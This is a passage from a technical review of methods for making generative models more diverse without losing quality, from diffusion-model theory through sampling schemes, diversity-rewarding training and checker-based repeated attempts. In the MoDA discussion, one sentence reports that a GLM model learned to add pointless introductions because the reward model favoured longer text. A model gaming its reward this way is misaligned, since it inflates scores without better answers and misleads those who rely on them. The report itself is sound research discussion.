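Real networks fall short of this ideal, and Kamb and Ganguli trace the originality of convolutional networks to two built-in limits. Locality means that the network updates each pixel using only nearby pixels, and equivariance means that it applies the same rule everywhere in the image. A network limited only by equivariance could only shift whole training images around. If it were limited only by locality, it could combine patches from different training images, but each patch would have to stay in its original position. When both limits apply, any patch can appear anywhere, so the network produces a mosaic of training patches that are consistent with their neighbours.

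In their simplest example, the training set contains one black image and one white image, and the model sets each pixel using only the 3-by-3 patch around it. The theory permits any image in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. This rules out a lone black pixel on white but allows vertical stripes at least two pixels wide. Dividing an image 32 pixels wide into 16 two-column bands, each black or white, alone gives 65,536 permitted patterns, all but two of them new.

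### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving the same starting noise to their equations and to trained networks, then comparing the resulting images one by one. They used four sets of small images, showing digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. For the best-predicted network on each set, the median r² (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) was between 0.90 and 0.96. They had to set the patch size at each step to match the trained networks, but the agreement is still much stronger evidence than a correlation between two average scores, because the theory predicts individual images.

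The equations also predict the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the equations produced the same deformities from the same noise. Late in the process, each pixel responds only to a patch less than about five pixels wide, so parts of the image further apart than that develop into legs or sleeves without any information about how many there already are.

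In these networks, novelty and error share a cause. Locality lets the model combine patches in ways that never occurred in training, and some of those combinations are impossible. This supports a shared cause better than any of the experiments on language models do.

Although errors and novelty share a cause, reducing errors may not reduce novelty equally. Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which let each part of an image use information from all the others. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their equations with such a model, the median r² fell to 0.77. A theory in which the model only copies training images did much worse, at 0.48. The model often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic that the equations predicted. Attention therefore appears to make images more coherent without turning them into copies, although the researchers judged coherence by eye and didn't count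 errors.

### Images between the possibilities

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation for impossible images. They count an output as a hallucination if the real source would never, or practically never, produce it, which is similar to the definition in the proofs.

The simplest test used single numbers instead of images. The training data consisted of 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, and each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05. The trained model mostly produced numbers from these clusters, but among 100 million samples some fell in the gaps. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster center, so the training distribution would almost never produce it. Such values became rarer when the researchers used more training data, and rarer between two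 clusters when they moved those clusters further apart.

Some samples land between clusters because the network learns a smoothed version of the ideal score function, which changes abruptly there. Between the clusters at 1 and 2, for example, the ideal function points towards 1 just below 1.5 and towards 2 just above it. Sampling with the ideal function instead of the network's produced no samples in the gaps.

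Image generators showed the same failure. In one experiment, every training image had three columns. The first had a 50% chance of containing a triangle, the second a square, and the third a pentagon. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did. A model trained on 5,000 clean photos of hands produced hands with missing or extra fingers.

These errors are often detectable during generation, because the network's running prediction of the finished image settles down for a valid output but keeps changing for an impossible one. On the shapes, a filter based on this difference removed 95% of the impossible images and kept 95% of the valid ones, which reduces a 5% failure rate to about 0.3%. On hands, it removed 80% of the bad images and kept 81% of the good ones. Since the filter discards few valid images, most of these errors aren't necessary for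 variety.

### What the two explanations share

In both accounts, the network fails to learn the exact score function, and its regular errors produce recognisable mistakes, but the accounts disagree about the cause. Kamb and Ganguli attribute the errors to how little of the image the network uses to compute each pixel, which typically leads it to combine correct parts wrongly. Aithal and colleagues attribute them to the smoothness of the function that the network learns, which typically produces a result between two valid outputs, either in the pixels or in the network's internal representation.

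Locality and interpolation are rival explanations for extra limbs and fingers, though both may contribute. Locality alone probably can't explain the hands, because the type of network that produced them normally includes attention layers. But the evidence for interpolation is weaker for hands than for single numbers, where the researchers could compare the network's score function with the true one.

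They also mean different things by a perfect model. Kamb and Ganguli's perfect model fits the training images, so it can only copy them. In the test with numbers, the true score function describes the distribution that the training data came from. A model that used it would keep producing new numbers near 1, 2 and 3 and practically none in the gaps. In that case, the network's imperfection accounts for all the errors but not for the novelty. A real network has only the training data, so it needs some built-in assumption to infer the distribution from those examples. Locality is one such assumption, and it works well for texture but badly for getting the number of legs right.

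### Diffusion models that write text

Text diffusion models start from a passage of blanks and fill them in over many steps, working on many positions at once. Users can raise the temperature as they can with other language models, but they can also use guidance. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More to Solve More*, write both as changes to the probability of each token y:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(γ × ψ(y))

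For temperature, ψ is the model's own score for the token, and γ is negative at temperatures above 1. In SAKE, ψ is instead high for tokens that differ in meaning from other tokens in the passage, especially nearby ones. If the passage isn't repetitive, ψ has little effect, and sampling mostly follows the model's own probabilities.

For example, when asked for five prompts for pictures of dogs, the ordinary model put "a blue sky in the background" in all five, while SAKE varied the breeds, activities and places. Each set of five prompts was a single output, so the example doesn't show how much separate outputs differ.

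Their programming results show whether separate attempts differ in a useful way. The table gives the share of problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, that LLaDA-8B solved in one attempt and in at least one of 32.

| Temperature | One attempt: ordinary | One attempt: SAKE | 32 attempts: ordinary | 32 attempts: SAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 32% | 41% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 32% | 53% | 59% |
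| 0.7 | 32% | 31% | 57% | 64% |

The paper emphasises SAKE's 15-point gain at a temperature of 0.2, but raising the ordinary model's temperature to 0.7 gives a slightly larger gain with the same one-point loss on single attempts. The fairer comparison is at 0.7, where SAKE adds seven points, so it still has an advantage over changing the temperature alone in this range. However, the ordinary model was still improving at 0.7, the highest temperature compared, so a higher one might have closed more of the gap.

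SAKE also did better than temperature when the model generated arithmetic series, such as 3, 7, 11. Raising the temperature produced more distinct series but sharply reduced the share that were valid, while SAKE reduced that share only slightly. The researchers report a similar advantage for stories and brainstorming, but there they measured quality by how predictable the text was to another model, and dull text can score well on that measure.

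*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) measures diversity between outputs and adds noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of to the token probabilities. In a test on 100 prompts, noise added early in generation changed the meaning of the text, while noise added late mostly changed the wording. The paper's method, TAPS, therefore adds noise early and removes it before the model settles the details. It also keeps the noisy representation close to the original, because unrestricted noise lowered quality from 7.30 to 6.73 without making the meanings more varied.

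With 16 stories per prompt, TAPS raised LLaDA's diversity of meaning from 34.8 to 41.0. Coherence, as rated by GPT-4o, fell from 6.05 to 5.98, and relevance rose from 5.07 to 5.31. The diversity of a second model, TraDo-8B, rose much less, from 52.2 to 53.8. On programming tasks, where tests can check the answers, average accuracy rose from 39.6% to 40.8%, which is within the margin of error. Among correct programs, the share with identical structure fell from 58% to 46%, so the extra variety was partly structural.

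The main experiments compare TAPS with the ordinary sampler and with cutoff rules such as top-p and min-p. Cutoff rules usually narrow the output, so they are easier to beat on diversity than a well-chosen temperature. TAPS also trades some quality for diversity. Tripling the noise on LLaDA raised diversity of meaning from 34.3 to 37.3 and lowered quality slightly, from 7.08 to 6.96.

The number of steps is another control in text diffusion. For one common type of model, more steps make the text more varied but less predictable to a separate language model. Training can improve the tradeoff too. In *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective for this type of model. With 64 steps, their model produced more predictable text than the older version did with up to 1,024 steps, at essentially the same level of variety.

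## Trials of methods meant to raise diversity without loss of quality

A new method is useful only if it does better than raising the temperature. In a fair test, researchers tune the temperature of the ordinary sampler until its average quality matches the new method's, then compare the diversity of their outputs. They also check that the new method doesn't produce more bad outputs or make quality less predictable.

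The second check matters because two samplers with the same average quality can have very different failure rates. Few of the trials below report more than averages.

### Spacing out the random draws

When a user asks for three answers, the software normally makes three independent random draws, which may all land on the same token. Arithmetic sampling, which Vilnis and colleagues introduced in 2023, spaces the draws evenly instead. Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, explains it with a circle on which each possible next token has an arc as long as its probability. The software picks one random point on the circle and places two more at a third of a turn and two thirds of a turn from it. For K outputs, point i lies at

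pᵢ = (p + (i − 1) / K) mod 1

where p is a random number between 0 and 1, and 1 is a full turn.

Suppose a model asked for a gift idea says "book" 40% of the time, "scarf" 30%, "mug" 20% and "candle" 10%. With three outputs, the two ways of drawing compare as follows:

| Result | Independent draws | Evenly spaced draws |
|---|---|---|
| No book | 21.6% | 0% |
| Three books | 6.4% | 0% |
| At least one candle | 27.1% | 30% |
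| Average number of candles | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After the first token, the software enlarges the arc where each point landed and divides it among the possible next tokens. Two points that land on the same token therefore still have different positions in the enlarged arc, and their texts will probably differ later.

Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, so each output has the same distribution as before, with the same average quality, failure rate and spread. Spacing out the points changes only which outputs appear together. This is true at any temperature, so someone who has already found a good temperature can keep it and space out the draws as well.

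For the same reason, arithmetic sampling can't make rare ideas more probable. Candles are slightly more likely to appear at least once, but only because the spaced draws never produce them twice. An idea with a probability of 0.1% has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in three outputs with either method.

Sato proves that if an output has probability P, then 1/P evenly spaced draws, rounded up, are certain to include it. For an output with a probability of 0.1%, 1,000 evenly spaced draws are enough, whereas 1,000 independent draws would miss it 37% of the time. The guarantee is of little use for long texts. A text of 20 tokens that each have a 50% probability has a probability of about one in a million, so guaranteeing its inclusion would take about a million draws.

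Evenly spaced points can also land on tokens that mean the same thing, because the order of the tokens around the circle normally has nothing to do with meaning. When Sato asked a small Qwen model to name a day when most people call home, two of the three points landed on "Christmas" and "christmas". His method, DAST, reorders the vocabulary so that similar tokens lie next to each other. The three answers then began with "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother".

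The software reorders the tokens by searching for a short route that visits every token's embedding once and returns to the start, as in the travelling salesman problem. The search took less than four minutes for each model tested, and the same order works for every later prompt.

Sato tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on ProtoQA, a set of questions that 100 people had answered. When asked what people usually do before leaving for work, 43 said shower, 30 said breakfast and 7 said lock the door. A model that gives all three answers earns 80 points, while one that gives "shower" three times earns 43. The final score is the points earned divided by the most points possible with three answers.

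On ProtoQA, arithmetic sampling and DAST both scored about 2 to 4 percentage points higher than independent draws. DAST's reordering added at most 0.33 of a point over ordinary arithmetic sampling, so nearly all the gain comes from the 2023 method. ProtoQA gives credit for common answers and none for ideas that none of the 100 people surveyed mentioned, so it measures coverage of familiar ideas rather than novelty.

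Sato didn't compare DAST with sampling at a tuned temperature. A higher temperature might have raised coverage as much as DAST did, but it would also have changed the quality of each answer.

### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can change the model's distribution, so it could in principle make rare ideas more probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that post-trained models repeat themselves largely because the people who rate answers prefer familiar text. To counter this, they have the model write several answers with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. Ordinary software then draws one joke according to those probabilities.

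*Verbalized Sampling* may help because it only requires the model to describe a distribution. Models are often better at this than at sampling from one, according to several studies cited in *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025). But most of the benefit may come from listing the responses together, since a model writing its fifth joke has the first four in its context and can avoid repeating them.

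*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a simpler request for all the answers at once. The researchers put each request either in the user's prompt or in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the model. The table shows the percentage of answers the models covered on a set of simple questions when allowed up to 50 answers.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
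|---|---|---|
| All answers, user's prompt | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| All answers with probabilities, user's prompt | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| All answers, system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| All answers with probabilities, system prompt (the original method) | 79.2% | 68.6% |

Asking for probabilities in the system prompt raised Llama's coverage by seven points, while asking for them in the user's prompt lowered GPT-4o's by more than five. In the other two cases, asking for probabilities changed coverage by about one point or less. Moving the request from the system prompt to the user's prompt made a much larger difference for both models. Listing many answers clearly works, but adding probabilities doesn't reliably improve coverage. Wrong answers in a list don't affect coverage, so it's unclear from these results whether either request raises the failure rate.

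### Having the model make its own random choice

Misaki and Akiba prompt the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. For a coin flip, the model might write "k7Q", add up the characters' standard numerical codes (107, 55 and 81) to get 243, and answer "tails" because the sum is odd.

The string doesn't have to be very random. Suppose that 70% of the characters the model writes have odd codes. If the characters are independent, the probability that the sum of n codes is odd differs from 50% by

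½ × |1 − 2 × 0.7|ⁿ

The difference is 20 percentage points for one character and about 0.005 for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar bound for choices with more than two options. They also prove a bound that lets each character depend on earlier ones, provided the model combines the characters with a suitable formula.

The tests covered five models and five kinds of choice, from a fair coin flip to a choice among nine options with unequal probabilities. In 24 of the 25 cases, the model's choices came closer to the intended proportions, and a standard measure of the error fell by 51% to 99%. The exception was QwQ-32B on a fair choice between two options, where it had already been close to 50–50.

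Quality cannot fall in these tasks, because the prompt lists the options and all of them are acceptable. In open-ended tasks, the model also has to generate good options. Misaki and Akiba report that on *NoveltyBench* their method gave more diverse answers than paraphrasing the prompt or raising the temperature, without lowering quality.

A retest in *Forty Shades of Blue* found the opposite for Qwen3-8B. When the model could reason before answering the *NoveltyBench* prompts, the random strings lowered its embedding diversity from 0.258 to 0.239 and its quality from 4.90 to 0.46. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades without the strings and 16 with them.

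Such a low quality score suggests that something went wrong, perhaps that strings or calculations ended up in the answers. Misaki and Akiba illustrate their method with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that may follow the instructions more dependably. The method has the practical advantage of working on reasoning models whose temperature users can't change, but anyone adopting it should first check the quality of their own model's answers.

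### Switching between a base model and its post-trained version

Wang and colleagues, who measured how much diversity Llama-3-8B lost in post-training, also developed a method called BACo that uses both versions of a model to write one text. At each step, the software chooses which version writes the next word. In the best-performing variant, the post-trained model takes over whenever its most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes the next word if

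max P_base < γ

The post-trained model generates the next token unless the base model gives every token a probability below the threshold γ.

Suppose γ is 0.3 and the text so far is "This summer, you could visit". Many places would fit, so the base model's most likely next word might have a probability of only 10%. That is below γ, so the base model generates the next word. If that word is "Santa", the one after it is almost certainly "Fe", and the post-trained model generates it. With a higher γ, the base model generates more of the words, which usually makes the outputs more varied and less polished.

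Unlike most trials, the one by Wang and colleagues compared whole curves of diversity against quality. They varied the temperature for each model alone and the threshold for BACo, and scored the outputs on 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. They then combined all the methods' results into one frontier and calculated how much of it came from each method. The table shows averages over three sets of open-ended tasks.

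| Method | Share of the frontier, diversity of meaning | Share of the frontier, diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, temperature sweep | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Post-trained model, temperature sweep | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| BACo | 40.5% | 24.9% |

BACo did best on measures of diversity in meaning, but the post-trained model did best on variety of wording. Wang and colleagues attribute the post-trained model's result to the long, low-quality texts it writes at high temperatures, which score well on variety of wording. Diversity in meaning matters more to someone who wants different ideas.

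They also ran a comparison at equal quality, using Llama-3.1-70B and the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. They set γ so that BACo's average reward matched that of min-p, at 8.08. They counted outputs with a similarity below 0.6 as truly diverse. These made up 15% of outputs with BACo, 8% with min-p and 5% with top-p.

A control experiment shows that summary scores can mislead. On *NoveltyBench*, Wang and colleagues measured the area under each method's curve of diversity against quality. The best version of BACo scored 0.474, and switching between the two models at random scored 0.451. But random switching mostly changed the wording, and on one measure that counts distinct meanings, it produced none of the best tradeoffs between diversity and quality. Combining two post-trained models scored only 0.014, which suggests that the variety comes from the base model.

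Four expert annotators judged BACo's outputs more diverse than the post-trained model's on 79% of *NoveltyBench* prompts and 64% of requests from real chatbot users. They also rated BACo's quality higher on *NoveltyBench*, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83, although the reward model's scores were almost equal, at 5.85 and 5.93. The annotators may have marked the post-trained model's answers down for repetition, or the reward model's scores may not have reflected faults that people noticed.

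BACo therefore passes the first part of the test on open-ended prompts, at least for diversity of meaning. It is unclear whether BACo passes the second part, because Wang and colleagues define quality as an average over each group of outputs, which could hide some failures.

With BACo, texts ended too early more often when the researchers raised the threshold to increase diversity. They suggest detecting unusually short texts and regenerating them, which should catch most truncated outputs but not complete answers that are bad.

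### Amplifying some of a model's weights

*CreativityNeuro* changes a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without further training. It runs the model on creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and on uncreative ones, such as "Be precise". For each prompt type, it scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of the signals that reach it. It then enlarges the weights that rank highly for the creative prompts but not for the uncreative ones.

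The researchers first asked six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to name ten nouns as different from one another as possible. The modified models scored higher than 94.1% of people on average, compared with 87.9% for models that only received creative examples in the prompt. The modified models also beat the best results from varying the sampling settings, although the temperatures tried ranged only from 0.9 to 1.2. But the researchers kept generating lists until they had 120 valid ones for each setting, so a method could produce many more invalid lists without lowering its score.

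In the second task, the models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, and the ideas had to be useful as well as original. People rated the ideas without knowing which version of the model had produced them. On average, the modified models' ideas scored 0.36 standard deviations higher for originality and 0.43 higher for surprise, but lower for usefulness. For example, one modified model proposed hollowing out a book to build a marimba, which raters found very original but not very useful.

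This is consistent with movement along a frontier. The unmodified models' more original ideas already tended to be less useful (the correlation of −0.49 mentioned in the discussion of Varshney's theorem). To check whether the frontier itself had moved, the researchers calculated a hypervolume, which here is the volume of all combinations of originality, surprise and usefulness that at least one response equals or beats. It was 15.2% larger for the modified models, but the p-value was 0.18, so a gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

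The change also lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.13 percentage points on average. When the researchers then left out the weights that were important for MMLU questions, accuracy fell by another 0.71 points. They conclude that the same weights support both divergent thinking and factual reasoning. That would fit the idea that creativity and factual accuracy are hard to separate, but they note that their way of scoring weights may have produced the result.

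### Rewarding diversity during training

The methods above work with an existing model, but developers can also make diversity part of post-training. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), by Lanchantin and colleagues, describes DivPO, which trains a model to prefer rare, good answers to common, poor ones. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), Chung and colleagues similarly give more weight to unusual, high-quality continuations. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes DARLING, which multiplies a quality score by a diversity score and uses the product as the reward.

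Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) change the penalty for drifting from the earlier model instead. That penalty has two parts, one that rewards a spread-out distribution and one that rewards answers the earlier model considered probable. Giving the parts separate weights, a and b, makes the objective

average reward + a × H(π) + b × Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

where H is the entropy, π is the new model's distribution and π₀ is the earlier model's. The distribution that maximises it is

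π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(b/a) × exp(r(y) / a)

Setting a = b = β gives the formula for ordinary post-training. Setting b = β and a = Tβ gives the formula for applying a temperature T to whole answers, which ordinary samplers can't do because they work one token at a time. Raising a alone can therefore make gibberish more probable, just as raising the temperature does.

*Forty Shades of Blue* presents a method called MoDA that tries to prevent this by giving credit for diversity only to good answers. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, with no description beyond "You are role 1" and so on. The reward for answer i is

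rᵢ = λ_q × qualityᵢ + λ_d × gᵢ × dᵢ + penalties

The λs are the weights on quality and diversity. The penalties reduce the reward for answers that are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted. The diversity score dᵢ is the distance in meaning from answer i to the most similar of the other five answers. If the answers include "navy", "navy blue" and "turquoise", then "navy" and "navy blue" have diversity scores near zero because they mean almost the same thing.

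The gate gᵢ is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, the researchers score five answers from the original model to the same prompt and calculate

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 5, so an answer that scores 4.9 gets no credit for being different. This floor is better suited to preventing failures than a reward based on the group's average, but it depends on the reward model scoring accurately.

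Once the model is trained, a user can get variety by running the prompt once for each role, or get a single answer by leaving the roles out. The original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six when asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. With the six roles, the trained model named six different books, including *The Great Gatsby* and Michael Connelly's *The Night Fire*. *The Night Fire* is a successful crime novel but probably a worse answer.

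After training, Qwen3-8B's outputs were more diverse on every task, but often lower in quality. In HypoBench, the model proposes hypotheses that would explain a dataset, and in PreScience, it writes the title and abstract of a future paper that builds on earlier ones. Each cell gives the value before and after training, and diversity is the average distance between embeddings.

| Task | Diversity, no reasoning | Quality, no reasoning | Diversity, with reasoning | Quality, with reasoning |
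|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NoveltyBench* | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.164 → 0.875 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.136 → 0.194 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

The researchers also trained a Llama model and a GLM model. Across all 12 combinations of model and task, diversity and quality both rose in four, though one of those gains was negligible. Diversity rose but quality fell in seven, and both fell in one.

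On HypoBench, the trained model gained so much diversity with so little loss of quality that it may well have a better frontier between the two. But the tables give only one set of results for the original model, so they don't show how much diversity a higher temperature would have added for the same loss of quality.

The researchers claim that MoDA beats every other method on both diversity and quality, but the plot behind this claim combines two kinds of output. Diversity is measured on open-ended prompts answered in the six roles, while quality is the accuracy on seven standard benchmarks answered without roles. The plot therefore shows that one model can give varied answers in one mode and accurate answers in the other, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the varied answers are good.

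A retest of DARLING shows how a reward that multiplies quality by diversity can go wrong. On PreScience, one version raised Qwen3-8B's diversity from 0.155 to 0.541 while quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. The product of the two rose from 0.66 to 1.26, so a reward of this form would nearly double even though the proposals got much worse. This result may not be typical, because DARLING was trained with different measures and the retest comes from the developers of a competing method. With MoDA, the GLM model learned to add pointless introductions to its answers because the reward model gave longer text higher scores.

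All these results are averages, so a drop in quality could mean that every answer got slightly worse or that a few failed completely.

Diversity can also help during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several solutions and learns which ones earn a reward. It learns little if all its attempts are the same. *PRISM* (2026) describes a training method that lets users control diversity, and reports that the method kept a model's attempts at mathematics and programming problems varied during later reinforcement learning. A program can check many of these answers, so an occasional bad attempt does much less harm than it would as a chatbot's only reply.

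### Which methods move the frontier

Arithmetic sampling is the only method here that clearly raises diversity without lowering quality, because it leaves the distribution of each output unchanged. The measured gain is small, at 2 to 4 points of coverage when a model gives three short answers, and the method doesn't help a model produce ideas to which it assigns very low probability.

BACo has the best evidence of a larger gain. On open-ended requests, it produced nearly twice as many truly diverse outputs as min-p at the same average quality, but nobody has shown that its failure rate is as low as min-p's. MoDA's gains are larger on some tasks, but they usually come with some loss of quality, and nobody has fairly compared it with adjusting temperature. The evidence for *CreativityNeuro* is consistent with it gaining diversity only by giving up as much quality as existing methods do. Results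 for the two prompting methods depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt.

Developers could apply arithmetic sampling to a model trained for diversity, since it needs only the model's token probabilities and would not change the quality of any single output. Training would make more good ideas probable, and the even spacing of arithmetic sampling would make the model less likely to repeat one.

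## Systems that generate many candidates and check them

Most of the methods so far try to make each output good. Another approach is to let the model produce bad outputs and use a checker to reject them. The checker can be a set of tests for a computer program, software that verifies a proof line by line, or a second model that grades essays. The user sees only what the checker accepts, so the model can generate varied candidates while the system's final output stays reliable. The proofs about hallucination assumed there was no way to tell unseen truths from errors, and a good checker provides one.

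### Success over repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Compare two samplers. The narrow one always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest. The varied one solves any problem 15% of the time. With a perfect checker, they solve these shares of the problems:

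| Attempts per problem | Narrow sampler | Varied sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 39% |
| 20 | 30% | 96% |

The varied sampler is half as good as the less varied one for someone who uses the first answer, but more than three times as good for someone who can check twenty answers.

Real models fall between these extremes, because some problems are much harder for them than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

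Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a second model. Mixing in Gemma-7B added only 1.6 percentage points, but it would have added about 5 if the two models failed independently.

### More attempts call for a higher temperature

In the earlier example of two questions, a model's success rates were 100% and 0% at temperature 0, and 70% and 30% at temperature 1. With ten attempts and a perfect checker, the model still solves only one of the two questions at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it solves the easier one almost always and the harder one 97% of the time.

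In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found this effect in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They wrote 164 programming problems, each with a set of tests. Under their measure, pass@k, a problem counts as solved if at least one of k programs passes its tests. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100.

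The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each and 70.2% with 100. Three problems printed in the paper show how extra attempts produce such gains. The model had a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving them in one attempt. With 100 independent attempts, it would almost certainly solve the first two and have about a 39% chance of solving the third.

Other experiments had similar results. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) reports that Codex did best at temperatures of 0 and 0.2 with one attempt, and at 0.6 and 0.8 with ten or 100. The lower temperatures did badly when Codex had more than one attempt.

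Randomness still helps only up to a point. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) tested LLaDA-8B, a text diffusion model, at a series of rising temperatures. At the lowest, it solved 45.7% of the problems with either one attempt or five. As the temperature rose, success with five attempts climbed to 59.6%, while success with one fell to 40.2%. At the highest temperature, so few programs worked that success dropped to 13.7% with five attempts and 4.3% with one.

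### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range

Developers also use checkers during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or programming problems and assigns the reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar ones more often.

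"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared how models did on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt or a few, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. In one training run, success with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success with 256 attempts fell.

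Training can raise a model's average success rate but reduce the number of problems it solves over many attempts if it makes likely successes more likely and rare ones rarer. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average has risen from 11% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the untrained model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in one of their models, whose success rates moved towards 100% on some problems and to zero on others.

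Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's narrowed the gap only slightly. This agrees with the evidence that temperature can't undo post-training. However, training a model on a stronger model's outputs did let it solve problems that its original version couldn't.

A model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the original model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and passing a full set of tests by guessing is very hard.

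This conclusion is disputed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the training does encourage correct reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum, which usually means problems arranged by difficulty, can take a model beyond its original range. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods, and the models they tested in early 2025 were small by today's standards. Their results are good evidence that this training often narrows a model's range, but they don't show that the narrowing is unavoidable.

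### What happens when the checker makes mistakes

Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts by the varied sampler, 1,500 are right and 8,500 are wrong. The checker accepts all 1,500 right answers and 425 of the wrong ones, so only about 78% of the accepted answers are right. In general, if the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the share of accepted answers that are right is

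tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more trustworthy.

An imperfect checker brings back the tradeoff between diversity and reliability, because the share of accepted answers that are right depends on the sampler's success rate. If a higher temperature cuts the success rate from 15% to 5%, for example, that share can fall from 78% to 51%. With a perfect checker, the user would only need about three times as many attempts to get a right answer.

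Extra attempts can do harm when some problems are too hard for the model. In the next table, both samplers use the same checker, and the user gets the first accepted answer. We assume that the narrow sampler gives a different wrong answer each time.

| Sampler | Attempts | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 30% | 3.5% | 66.5% |
| Narrow | 20 | 30% | 44.9% | 25.1% |
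| Varied | 1 | 15% | 4.3% | 80.8% |
| Varied | 20 | 76.8% | 21.8% | 1.4% |

Twenty attempts give the narrow sampler no new right answers. They only give the checker more chances to accept a wrong one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in practice. They generated at least 200 programs per problem with each model, accepted those that passed the original HumanEval tests, and ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which were correct. A correct program earned one point, and an accepted wrong one lost between zero and eight. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number for a weak model could be zero. Some weak models couldn't match one attempt by GPT-4o however many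 programs they generated.

Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when a weaker model had written them. Iyengar reports an apparently opposite result, that wrong programs are more likely to pass when a stronger model wrote them. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B passed, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o.

Both can be true because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong model 90%. With those acceptance rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. But the strong model's remaining errors are hard to catch, so developers need to retest the checker whenever they change the model.

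### Searching with an automatic score

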